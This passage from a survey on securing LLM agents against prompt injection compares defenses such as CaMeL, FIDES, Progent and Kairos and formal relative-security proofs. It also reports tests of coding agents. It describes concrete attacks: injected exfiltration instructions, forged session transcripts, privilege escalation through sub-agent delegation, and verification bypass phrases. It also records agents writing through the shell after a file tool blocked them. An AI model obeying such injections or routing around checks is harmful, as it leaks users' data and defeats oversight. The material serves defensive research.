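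Wang explains the difference with a bound. If the model flags an attack with probability d, and the software then stops with probability e, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − de. With e near zero, nearly every attack should succeed. Only 48.3% did, so about half the attacks must have failed for reasons the bound leaves out. The comparison is still good evidence that acting on warnings matters, because the model that issued them stayed the same.

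The warnings also varied in quality. Among ten models with public weights, the strongest planner was the worst at spotting harmful steps. With one kind of attack, an attacker who could try eight versions evaded the defenses 58.9% of the time.

The damage a mistaken judgment can do depends on how designers combine the model's judgment with fixed rules. Let P be the set of actions that the rules permit, and J the set that the model approves. If the harness executes only actions in both sets, P ∩ J, an attacker who fully controls the model's verdict still cannot get anything outside P. If the model can also grant exceptions, the harness executes anything in P ∪ J, and that attacker can get any action the harness can carry out. Jing suggests the first arrangement for future work, with fixed rules that override the model wherever they apply, but did not test it. Under that arrangement, the attacker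 can still get any action in P, which has to include sending files if the user wants the agent to email files to her accountant.

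## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce tighter limits than a general permission to send files if it works out which actions each task needs or tracks which source supplied each part of a tool call. Designs that do this treat the model as an untrusted program whose output an attacker may control.

### A planner that never reads the page

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One, the planner, reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The other, the reader, reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and stores the reader's output in named variables.

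If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the planner sends the controller three instructions: fetch the page and store it as PAGE, have the reader summarize PAGE and store the result as SUMMARY, and show SUMMARY to the user. The planner receives only these names. The reader does receive the sentence about the private file and may well follow it, but it can only return text, which the controller displays without acting on it. Commands now travel separately from the page's text, much as they have on the telephone network since Signaling System 7.

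An attacker can still influence any step that uses the reader's answer. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an agent that uses the user's private notes to answer an email. The planner gives both texts to the reader and sends back whatever the reader writes. An instruction in the email can get the reader to copy the notes into the reply, which the planner then sends to the attacker. The attacker only changes the contents of a tool call that the user wanted, without adding a new one.

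### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter that records where every value came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize a page and email the summary to her accountant, and types both addresses herself. The planner reads only this request and writes a short program:

```
page = fetch_page(page_address)
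summary = ask_reader("Summarize this page", page)
send_email(to=accountant_address, body=summary)
```

The interpreter accepts a restricted form of Python and runs only these lines. Nothing on the page can add a line, because the planner finished the program before the interpreter fetched the page.

As the program runs, the interpreter attaches a provenance label to each value, listing its sources and who may read it. The accountant's address is labeled as coming from the user, and the page as coming from the web and readable by anyone. The reader's answer takes the combined labels of everything the reader received, so the summary is also labeled as coming from the web. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, although the labels describe data and do not by themselves authorize a program to do anything.

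Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient's address come from the user and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the body. Both conditions hold here, so the email goes out. If the program had taken the address from the page, the interpreter would have stopped and asked the user to approve the call.

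The sentence about the private file now has little effect. If the reader writes "send the private file" into the summary, the accountant will receive an odd email, but no line of the program reads the file. If the task did require the file, any text the reader produced from it would carry the file's label, and the interpreter would block that text from being sent to a stranger. The program gives the agent fixed places where each source of data may be used, which Hardy's compiler had and a model lacks.

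These labels would also stop the agent with the private notes from leaking them. Dongol proved that this holds for a simplified version of CaMeL's labels, whatever the agent does. But it holds because the monitor blocks every reply the agent computes from the notes, including the honest one the user wanted.

Labels on data can also miss information that a program reveals through which branch it takes. In another of Dongol's examples, the program queries the reader about the notes and the email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so the policy check passes. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns one bit about them. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol did not model, is meant to prevent this by also labeling values with the conditions that led to them.

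CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, email and similar applications, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures and add that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, measured a much larger drop in completed tasks when they ran CaMeL with its policies switched on, using GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, but even without an attack the agent completed only 38.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.7% without the defense. This test used a different model from the earlier one, and nobody was there to approve the calls that CaMeL stopped. A user who answered CaMeL's questions would recover some of the lost tasks, but answering them would be an added burden.

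### Labels in FIDES, rules in Progent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues described in 2025, lets the planner choose each step after seeing earlier results, as most agents do. Every message and tool result has an integrity label for how far others can rely on it and a confidentiality label for how secret it is. When the agent computes a value z from x and y,

integrity(z) = min(integrity(x), integrity(y))

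confidentiality(z) = max(confidentiality(x), confidentiality(y))

A text that draws on both a public web page and a private file is as unreliable as the page and as secret as the file. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software checks whether the data behind the decision to make the call is reliable enough and whether the call's contents may go to their destination.

The integrity rule is Biba's low-water mark. FIDES reduces the resulting loss of function by letting the planner handle an untrusted result as a variable without reading its contents, as in Willison's pattern. The planner keeps its high integrity label as long as its next step does not depend on those contents.

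Labels are reliable only if they are assigned correctly in the first place. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Labeling systems also generally trust whatever the user types, so they will trust an attacker's text if the user is tricked into pasting it.

Progent (Shi et al., 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against explicit rules. For the accountant's summary, the rules might allow the agent to fetch the one page and to send email only to the accountant's address. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent around a new planner. But because Progent doesn't trace data, it cannot determine where the body of an email came from. If text on the page led the agent to send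 the private file to the accountant, a rule that checks only the recipient would permit it.

Ordinary code makes the comparison, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can widen them as tool results arrive. An attacker who cannot get past the rules may be able to persuade the model that writes them. Shi and colleagues tried this on their own system, Progent, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Progent had reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

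### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, as both the agent and the rule writer. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each task with every injection for its application, and ran the full set three times. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorized step to get the rule writer to allow it.

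| Application | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent resisted attack much better than the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. But the test used only one handwritten attack template against one weak model, and the attack may have been poor. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its mild wording, chosen to reassure the rule writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not try attacks optimized with the model's weights, or attacks that reach their goal using only calls the rules permit.

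The averages also obscure differences between Workspace and banking. Workspace provides no evidence about the defense, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without one. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded 1.8 points more often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation, but the deviations they report are 0.7 and 1.3. Both success rates are low, so the defense is hardly broken, though the increase suggests that a stronger adaptive attack is worth trying.

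Progent reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. It also required about fifteen times as many model calls per task, because the rule writer ran after every tool call.

### Comparing an agent with one that cannot be injected

To prove that no attack can succeed, researchers need an exact statement of what the agent must not do. Noninterference is one such statement, but it is too strict for a useful agent. In November 2026, Dongol proposed comparing the agent with a reference agent instead. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The idea comes from work on Meltdown and Spectre, where researchers compare a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order.

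For each run r of an agent, let Sec(r) be the user's secrets, Act(r) the text the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) the tool calls the attacker can observe. Two runs with different secrets form a leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

If the attacker does the same thing in two runs and sees different results, he learns something about the secrets, which is a leak. The agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has a leak between the same secrets, starting from the same memory. The attacker's text may be different in the reference runs.

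One of Dongol's insecure agents, which can fetch web pages, looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number attached, so two runs with different account numbers produce different requests. The reference agent never fetches anything for this task and has no matching leak, so the insecure agent fails the test.

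The same agent passes if the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol proves more generally that every plan is relatively secure if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call.

Under this comparison, disclosures that the user intended are also acceptable. Suppose she lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that gets the agent to send the calendar is not a violation, since a real meeting request would have obtained the same information. It becomes a violation if the agent also sends her password reset code, because no email could get the reference agent to send that code.

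Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker used for seL4, with help from Claude Code. They depend on assumptions about the agent's software:

- A trusted program runs the plan, and the model reaches tools and untrusted text only through the monitor.
- The attacker cannot see refusals.
- He cannot write to the sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers does not qualify.
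- A fresh session erases everything the model kept from untrusted text.
- A tool's reply does not depend on the request. This excludes a search engine that the attacker runs.

The general result also assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on how the monitor responds. The theory does not cover the many agents in use today whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow.

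A proof of relative security also doesn't show that the agent remains useful. A monitor that refuses every call satisfies relative security, and withdrawing the email tool after the first untrusted read blocks a planned reply as well as an injected one. The comparison doesn't reveal these losses because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities.

The definition can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent lets anyone submit one guess at a PIN and reports whether it is right. For any two PINs, some guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN counts as relatively secure, although one guess would normally reveal very little. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by requiring the reference agent's input to depend only on what the attacker wrote, not on the secret.

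### Leaks and unwanted actions

A prompt injection may trigger a payment that empties an account without revealing any information. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, therefore adds relative integrity, which compares the agent's actions with those of a reference agent. If an injection changes the agent's actions, the reference agent must be able to produce the same sequence of actions from the same trusted inputs, given some text from the attacker.

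Suppose the user asks her agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent obeys an injected instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, it violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Obeying an instruction to change the payee to Mallory doesn't violate it, because the reference agent pays whomever the invoice names, so the attacker could have achieved the same thing without an injection by naming Mallory on the invoice.

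Dongol judged small models of common defenses by both standards:

| Defense | No added leak | No added action |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw tools only after also reading a secret | No | No |
| Allow fetches from one listed address | Yes | No |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Two models without labels | No | Yes |
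| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Yes | Yes |
| User approves the next use of a tool | No | No |
| User approves one exact call | Yes | Yes |

Most of these verdicts apply to one example agent, and some only to the attack in that example, but they still show why the details of an approval matter. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injection can use up that approval to send her private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she had approved. If she instead approves an exact recipient and text, the injection can't send anything else.

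Even an agent that meets both standards can be unsafe. In one of Dongol's examples, a support desk uses a model to check customers' identity before giving out their order details. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model accepts it. The action is not new, because a customer with the right credentials would receive the same reply. The reference agent also already leaks something about the credentials, because it confirms or rejects guesses. But the attacker can now get any customer's order details with the same false claim, which no single guess would allow.

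This agent fails Dongol's third standard, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to match both the leak and the actions. The fix is to have the model only extract the credentials from the email and have ordinary code compare them. Players of the online game Tensor Trust had found the same weakness. The input "[correct password]" got past 43 defenses in which a model checked the access code.

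### Wrong values in permitted calls

As the invoice with Mallory's name shows, these designs can all restrict which calls an agent makes and where the arguments come from, but none can verify that a permitted value is true. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a payee that came from an email, but the user may not know that the name is wrong. The designs are not meant to prevent harm from text alone, such as a misleading summary, and Debenedetti and colleagues say so of CaMeL.

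*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes an industrial maintenance agent that estimates how long a machine will last and orders repairs. An attacker who slightly distorts the sensor readings can make the agent report that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left. The agent is allowed to order the repair, and the number comes from an approved source, but acting on it would be an expensive mistake.

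Their monitor uses physics to catch such values. A machine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs, so a sudden jump in the estimate is suspicious. The monitor also compares the urgency of the agent's decision with the urgency a fixed rule derives from the sensor data. Injections that keep the urgency correct but change other fields of the work order still get through. Few tasks have rules as firm as these physical limits, and there is no such rule for what a fair summary of a web page should contain.

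### What a refusal reveals

A program learns that an access failed when the processor traps. An agent learns the same from a refused tool call and can pass that information on. In Chinaei's (2026) *Causality Laundering*, an agent follows an injected instruction to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses with "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. Still following the injection, the agent emails that fact to the attacker. Systems that label data do not flag the email because it contains no data from the file. By trying many files, an attacker could map which protected files exist on a computer.

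Chinaei's monitor adds each refusal to its record of where data came from. It then treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by the refusal and blocks it. This stopped the attack in the one scenario that tested it, but an agent often has good reason to do something else after a refusal, and Chinaei acknowledges that the monitor may block harmless calls. The problem could be worse, because the published procedure records the second refusal in the same way as the first. If followed exactly as written, it would block every later call in the session.

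A refusal can leak information even if the agent never mentions it. Suppose a monitor lets the agent fetch one newsletter and no other address. In Dongol's example, an injection tells the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's site if it is 1. The monitor blocks any request to the attacker's site, but anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns the bit. If the attacker can also see error messages or logs, the refusals may show which tools the user has enabled.

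Debenedetti and colleagues showed that their own system, CaMeL, has related side channels. For example, an attacker can cause an error that stops the program only for some secrets, then watch whether the next visible step happens. As with Meltdown, the secret leaks without any rule being broken. Monitors can reduce these leaks by giving the same uninformative message for every refusal, but this makes it harder for users and developers to find out why a task failed.

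### Who writes the rules

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's permissions have to be worked out from the user's latest request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change, but the agent's context window now contains text that strangers wrote on the page. Keeping that text in the context while choosing new permissions exposes the choice to prompt injection. Clearing the context first is safe, but the agent then loses its memory of the task.

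To enforce permissions outside the model, someone has to write rules for every task or trust a model to predict them. If that second model sees only the user's request, it is hard to attack but may not foresee what the task needs. Letting it see tool results as well allows it to adjust the rules, but an attacker can then influence it through those results.

Data-dependent tasks make this worse. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. In such cases CaMeL asks the user, who may start approving everything if asked too often.

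AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to discover the next steps as it goes. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison of defenses on the benchmark because CaMeL fixes its program at the start. Progent held the attack success rate to 1.7%, but even without attacks the agent completed only 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% when it had no defense.

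### Deciding later

Part of the problem is that these monitors have to allow or refuse a call immediately, often before anyone could know whether it is harmful. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a project by following a guide on the web, and one step is to install a script that runs whenever she saves a version of her work. Many legitimate guides include this step. Refusing the call would therefore break ordinary installations, but allowing it may let the agent install an attacker's script.

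Kairos, a system built by Hempel and colleagues, can let an agent keep working before accepting or rejecting its changes. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks everything that crosses the boundary, so tool calls and scripts the agent wrote go through the same checks. When the agent writes a script, Kairos puts the file in a temporary copy of the project, and the agent continues as if the file were in place. If the script later tries to send out the user's private key, Kairos blocks that request and discards the script, leaving the real project unchanged.

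Kairos handles each file change or network request in one of three ways:

1. It refuses the action if one of the operator's rules forbids it.
2. It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as the destination, match values from trusted sources, and the destination may receive the data.
3. It holds the action in all other cases, until a person or a second language model decides.

It can hold a request that changes something on another computer by giving the agent a stand-in response. It cannot hold a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the real answer to continue, so the second model has to decide immediately whether to allow it.

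If the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves before the monitor releases it, even if the agent is entirely malicious. Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right things. That depends on the operator's policy and on the second model, so Hempel and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. In one of them, AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites its injections over six rounds.

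| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks / tasks | AgentDyn: attacks / tasks | AutoDojo: attacks / tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% / 82.7% | 37.8% / 53.3% | 52.4% / 66.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% / 78.2% | 1.7% / 6.7% | 7.7% / 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 38.0% | | |
| Kairos | 2.7% / 85.1% | 1.7% / 51.7% | 8.8% / 65.3% |

The first figure in each pair is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. For the last two benchmarks, the figures for other defenses come from the benchmarks' own publications.

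To test what waiting contributed, the researchers had Kairos refuse everything it would otherwise have held. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks instead of 85.1%. Most of the protection therefore came from the fixed policy, while the second model restored most of the agent's ability to complete tasks. Kairos used 17.7% more tokens than the undefended agent in normal runs and 33.6% more under attack, far less than CaMeL's overhead.

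Hempel and colleagues rank the defenses by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail, which puts Kairos first. Stopping the 2.7% of attacks that still succeed against Kairos would add only 2.3 points to its score of 82.8. Someone whose agent holds a signing key would care much more about those attacks and might prefer CaMeL.

Untrusted text can also mislead the second model. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's. An attacker who fully controlled this model could do anything no rule expressly forbids. The researchers deliberately tested without such rules so that the results would not depend on anticipating the attacks, but an operator would need these rules to limit the damage.

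Kairos identifies values by matching text because it has no access to the agent's internals. If an injection makes the agent encode the private file before sending it, the text no longer matches. Kairos would still hold the request if the destination were new, but not if the policy already trusted the site. Holding actions also makes long tasks harder to complete. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defense, because later steps often needed the result of an action that Kairos was still holding.

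The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected Kairos to them through an adapter that reports the name and arguments of each call. At the real boundary, Kairos receives only file operations and network requests, with less information about the purpose of each. The researchers measured the delay at the real boundary, about two milliseconds per operation, but the attack success rates come from the simulated tools.

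## How outside enforcement fails in deployed agents

Like the research systems CaMeL, Progent and Kairos, the coding agents that programmers use every day have checks outside the model. Their file tools refuse certain paths, sandboxes restrict the programs they start, and the agents prompt the user to approve a command before it runs. A guarantee needs such a check, because only a check outside the model holds regardless of what the model writes. But the check also has to cover every route to what it protects and work from correct information. Multics had trouble with both requirements. The 645's processor skipped its access check for one arrangement of instructions, and Karger and Schell planted their trap door in the routine that set the ring brackets.

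### A checklist from the textbooks

In the paper where they grade defenses against Anderson's requirements, Li and colleagues also compared coding agents with operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms, such as process identifiers, memory limits and system clocks, from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature.

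| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 | Works much as it does in an operating system |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but the protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found |
| Changed | 14 | Exists but behaves differently, as when resuming a session restores its text but not its running programs |

Only four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections, and all four operate at the boundary between the agent and the computer, as a sandbox does.

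The figure of 65 doesn't measure how unsafe agents are, because the list gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege rings. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the verdict also rests on Li and colleagues' own analysis of documentation and design, and "missing" means only that they found nothing. The list is useful for finding places that nobody had examined. For example, existing classifications of agent attacks had no category for time, but textbooks describe a system clock, so the group checked whether agents have a trustworthy one.

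They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms, mostly ones where it was unclear from the documentation whether a limit was enforced by software or only stated in the prompt. Every run began in a fresh container without internet access, and all three harnesses used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a fixed script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test what the harness would permit regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose its own actions, with five runs per setting. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two.

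The experiments tested whether a boundary held, not how often an attacker would get through it. Even when all five runs gave the same result, the true rate of that result could be as low as 57%. The scripted runs still help sort faults, because a fault that remains when a script replaces the model is an ordinary engineering problem that programmers can fix in the usual way.

### Checks that cover one tool

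Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, in which the harness stops asking for approval. But a shell command can write to the same place. When the model chose its own actions, with no attacker involved, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine a request is going to, but a scripted shell command reached an internal machine under all three harnesses, including Codex CLI. With the real model in place of the script, the agent reached that machine in all five runs under Codex CLI, one under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions and tools each harness gives the model, since the model was the same and nothing blocked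 the shell.

Like GCOS III, these checks fail Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The bypass results are somewhat less alarming than they sound, because a user who chooses that mode has deliberately given up most protection. In other modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for permission. Still, someone who saw the file tool refuse a write could reasonably believe that the limit applied to the whole agent. Enforcing the limit on the process would fix this, because it would then apply to whichever program tries to write.

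In bypass mode, all three agents could also overwrite their own settings files, and Gemini CLI's agent could do so in a more restrictive mode too. The group did not show that the harness would adopt the changes, but writable settings files still fall short of Anderson's requirement of tamper resistance.

### Records that the agent can edit

A harness saves a transcript of each session so that the user can resume it later. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI let the agent rewrite this transcript. When Li and colleagues added a forged record in the right format and resumed the session, all three harnesses tested loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. The harnesses ignored records in the wrong format, so they were checking a record's format but not its source.

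The group does not regard this as an exploit in itself, because it requires write access to the user's files. But an agent normally has that access, so a session that goes wrong can affect later ones. The notes that agents keep between sessions carry the same risk. Under all three harnesses, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's context window at the next session, and a copy remained in the transcript even after the file was deleted.

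The transcript also serves as the agent's audit log. An operating system's kernel writes its own log so that the programs it monitors can't change the record. A harness could provide the same protection with two well-known techniques, keeping an append-only log that the agent cannot write to and verifying saved records before loading them.

The clock was safer than the checklist suggested when a file contained a false date. This changed no action in 30 runs, because the agent got the date from the computer. But when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. In the first case, the model's habit of checking the date made up for a missing mechanism. A harness could supply the time itself, so that safety would not depend on the model's habits.

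### One agent with everyone's privileges

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents that are more open-ended. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer, answers people through messaging apps, and can install skills written by strangers. IronClaw is a version rebuilt for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

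The group tried 16 attacks on each agent, up to three times per attack. Some came from a person messaging the agent and others from a malicious skill. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the results did not depend on the agent's account. For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
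|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

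Pirch and colleagues did not retest any agent after adding protections, so the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, which is the same agent in a container. The container stopped five attacks that rewrote the agent's own code, changed its configuration, read secrets from two places on the computer, or fetched an arbitrary web address. It did so without a better model or any change to OpenClaw itself. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five sandboxing attacks, but the researchers had to turn it on because its developers leave it off by default.

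A container surrounds the whole agent, so it doesn't separate the agent's users from one another. In all four products, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret. All four also sent messages to outsiders, although their designers meant them only to reply. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate session store and workspace. This is again ordinary engineering, which time-sharing systems needed in the 1960s. Separating one tool's output from the next tool call is harder, because the model often needs that output to decide what to do.

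Partial protection often failed. IronClaw's sandbox kept most attackers out, but a small mistake let one change its configuration. Even at a leading laboratory, isolation depends on how it is configured. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's supposedly isolated evaluation agents had coordinated through a shared message board.

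The researchers ran these tests with a mid-sized Qwen model, then repeated them on two of the agents with stronger models. They conclude that the choice of model hardly matters for a substantial part of the attacks. The IronClaw results fit that conclusion, since GPT-5.5 prevented one of the seven attacks that had succeeded. The OpenClaw results fit it poorly, because successful attacks fell from 16 to 5. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a persistent attacker might get some of the blocked ones to work. But the contrast suggests that OpenClaw's safety depended largely on the model's willingness to refuse, whereas IronClaw's depended more on its software.

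Agents also share their privileges with sub-agents, which departs from the principle of least privilege. A harness can start a sub-agent, a separate run of the model with its own context window, to handle part of a task. In all 45 runs of Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

### Text that gains rank on the way

Starting a sub-agent creates a less obvious problem. The harness puts the request to the sub-agent in the user role, even though the main agent wrote it, perhaps after reading a file that told it what to delegate.

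He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call the result instruction privilege escalation. They rank the roles as tool < user < system, so that higher means more privileged, the reverse of ring numbers. Let P(c) be the level at which a piece of text c first reached the agent, and H(c) the level that the harness gives it in a later context window. Escalation occurs when

H(c) > P(c)

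In one case, Codex read a file that asked it to start a server. The server's code openly let outsiders run commands, and the model, GPT-5.5, recognized this and refused. When the harness passed the same request to a sub-agent as a user message, the same model started the server. This differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, in which a model gives a genuine marker too little weight. Here the model respected the marker, but the harness had wrongly marked the file's request as a user message. Training a model to rely more on markers would not fix this problem and could make it worse.

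He et al. tested six coding harnesses, each with one model, on 13 objectives that included stealing credentials, deleting a database and giving an outsider control of the computer. All the hostile text came from ordinary project files, and the harmful code was in plain view. As a baseline, they tried three known injection methods, with up to ten attempts each. They then tried to reach the same objectives through delegation, also with up to ten attempts.

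| Harness | Objectives reached by the best known injection | Delegation: attempts that succeeded | Delegation: with automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | |
| Qwen Code | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | |
| OpenCode | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | |

Delegation reached all 13 objectives on every harness. Three of the harnesses offer automatic review, in which a second model decides whether each action may run, but this made little difference. One baseline, the fake-reasoning attack of Ye and colleagues, reached four objectives on Gemini CLI and none on the other harnesses.

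The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the label, because the researchers adapted their delegation attacks to the model, with a subtler version for Claude Code, while the baseline attacks followed published recipes. The server case is better evidence because the request stayed the same, but it is only one case. Once the text had gained its new rank, between 87% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the harness, which is further evidence of the label's effect.

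Besides delegation, attacks can use long-term goals or scheduled tasks, which some harnesses store and later present to the model as user messages. The group tested four such features in three products and reached all 13 objectives with each. They also tested custom sub-agents, whose instructions the harness loads at the system level. When those instructions openly described the harmful change, Claude Code's model refused all 13 times, while OpenCode's complied all 13 times, so a model can still refuse some harmful instructions that the harness mislabels. When the instructions only pointed to a separate file containing the harmful code, the attack reached all 13 objectives in every harness.

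A kernel that fills in a descriptor wrongly causes the same sort of failure, because the processor then enforces the wrong ring numbers. Multics kept programs from granting more privilege than they had themselves, but the harnesses have no such rule. A main agent that has been reading untrusted files can write a request, and the harness gives that request the user's rank.

Relabeling is an ordinary engineering fault by the test of the scripted runs, because the harness would also relabel a request from a script. Programmers could have the harness record the sources of every delegated request and give the request the level of its least trusted source, as Biba's low-water mark does. That would stop the escalation, but it would bring back the low-water mark's loss of function, since an agent that had read one untrusted file could no longer delegate anything with the user's authority. Unlike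 the relabeling, this loss follows from using a language model, because no software can separate the user's words from the file's in the request that the model writes.

### A model in place of the user

Most coding agents originally prompted the user to approve risky commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore built the automatic permission review that He and colleagues tested. This review judges proposed actions from part of the session's record.

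The case for automatic review is strong if the alternative is a tired person. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, Anthropic's version of automatic review, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so an engineer responsible for a live database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

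Automatic review in OpenAI's Codex also stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and the reviewer decides only on requests to go beyond it. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. The sandbox is a fixed rule, but the reviewer can grant exceptions to it, so the guarantee is only as strong as the reviewer's judgment.

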